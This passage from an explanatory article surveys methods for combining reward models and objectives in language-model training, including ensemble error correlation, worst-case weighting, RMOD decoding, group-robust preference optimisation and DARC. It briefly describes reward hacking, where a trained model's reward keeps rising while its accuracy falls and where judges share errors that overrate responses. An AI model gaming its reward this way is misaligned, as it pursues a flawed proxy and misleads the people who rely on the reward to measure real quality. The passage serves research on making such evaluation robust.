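With five models, this is 0.2σ² if the errors are independent but 0.6σ² if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula and prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because a response they all overrate looks exactly like a good one. Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion about training. With n unbiased reward models, training on their mean approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n, but if the reward models share a bias, the trained model learns it.

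Even models from different developers may be too similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from four families to train one of them on mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab compared the minimum with the mean. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, and five judges scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer to 10.8% of the problems, and choosing by the highest mean gave 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The minimum also overstated the quality of the chosen answers more than the mean did. Using all five judges was 2.8 percentage points better than using one. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test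 is too small to rule out a real difference, but it doesn't support the earlier case for the minimum.

### Robustness to unknown weights

The worst-objective rule is easier to defend as robust when the trainer doesn't know the right weights. The lowest reward equals the lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, so maximizing it gives the highest weighted sum that can be guaranteed whatever the right weights are.

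A trainer who knows something about the weights gives up a lot of reward for this guarantee. If the first weight is certainly between 0.4 and 0.6, A's weighted sum is at least 4.2, while B's is 4 for any weights. When the range of possible weights is centred on 0.5, B gives the better guarantee only if the range extends below 0.375. The full worst-objective rule also covers the case where only one objective matters, which few trainers believe.

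The guarantee also applies only to the rewards as given. If one reward has the wrong zero point or its reward model is faulty, the rule guarantees a minimum level of the wrong quantity.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply this idea while the model generates text, without retraining it. Their method, RMOD, repeats these steps:

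1. Sample 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens long.
2. For each objective, use a separately trained model to predict the final reward that each continuation would lead to.
3. Find the weights that are worst for the best policy over these continuations, including a KL penalty.
4. Add the continuation with the highest weighted sum under those weights to the response.

The last step is a shortcut, so the guarantee may not hold. Suppose equal numbers of continuations lead to A, B and C. The worst-case weights are then 0.5 and 0.5. With these weights, A and C score 5 and B scores 4, so the method picks A or C, either of which has a lowest reward of 1. The guarantee applies to a policy that randomises between A and C, not to a single choice. Later continuations may restore some balance, since the method computes new weights each time.

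When GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the lower of RMOD's two results beat the unmodified model's lower result on 59.1% of prompts. The same decoding method with equal weights reached 57.6%. With about 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so this difference could be chance. RMOD's advantage was larger when measured with the reward models, and it persisted with up to ten objectives, though both methods did worse as objectives were added. Finding the weights adds less than 4.5% to the generation time, but both methods take about ten times as long as ordinary generation. A model that Son and colleagues trained on RMOD's responses reached 57.9% at ordinary speed.

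### Robustness across groups and raters

The same mathematics applies when a user's group is unknown. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation by minimising the highest average loss of any group. Their method, GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same acronym. After each training example, the weight of that example's group grows by a factor of exp(η · loss · N/N_g), where N is the total number of examples and N_g is the number from that group. Dividing by N_g keeps a small group's weight from growing more slowly merely because its examples come up less often.

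The prompt also includes the user's group, so the model can answer each group differently without finding one compromise for all of them. The groups instead compete for the model's limited capacity and training.

In the main test, Gemma-2B learned to predict the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the robust method lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy compared with the same training without group weights. It gave most of the extra weight to two groups whose answers the model had predicted worst before this training. Each example paired a country's most popular answer with a randomly chosen alternative, so the labels contained no disagreement within a country. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when a group's loss is high only because its members disagree. Ramesh and colleagues report no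 significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They suggest mixing the worst-case and average objectives when the worst case alone is too cautious.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between people who rate the same response. It scores each response in a fixed set by taking the averaged soft minimum of different people's ratings, a formula that Park and colleagues derived from axioms, and picks the highest-scoring response. With α = −1, ratings of 8 and 4 give a score of about 4.7, so the response loses to one that both raters give 5.5. When several reward models supply the scores, the method first puts them on a common scale for each prompt and then applies a second soft minimum across the models.

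Human raters gave the best version of the method an average of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for picking the response with the highest mean score. On the worst tenth of prompts, the averages were 7.62 and 6.73. The gain was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least and 1.04 where they disagreed most.

Both methods chose from the same responses, so if the scores had been accurate, picking the highest mean score would have produced the highest mean rating. The cautious rule achieved a higher average rating because some of the high scores were wrong, and penalising unstable scores helped to avoid them. Zou and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for caution against overestimates, but weaker evidence about fairness between raters with different tastes.

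### Averaging within objectives, protecting between them

The worst-objective rule protects against unknown weights and scores that are too high, but it is more sensitive than a weighted sum to arbitrary zero points and scores that are too low. A weighted sum works with unknown zero points and reduces the effect of independent errors, but it does not protect against wrong weights. The geometric mean works with unknown units but needs a true zero.

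A developer can use different rules for different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two objectives are equally good and each is scored by three reward models, all with independent errors of standard deviation s. Taking the minimum of all six scores gives a result that is 1.27s too low on average. Averaging the three scores for each objective first, and then taking the minimum of the two averages, reduces this bias to 0.33s and still protects the weaker objective. Averaging does not remove errors that the three models share, and finding those requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or problems with known answers.
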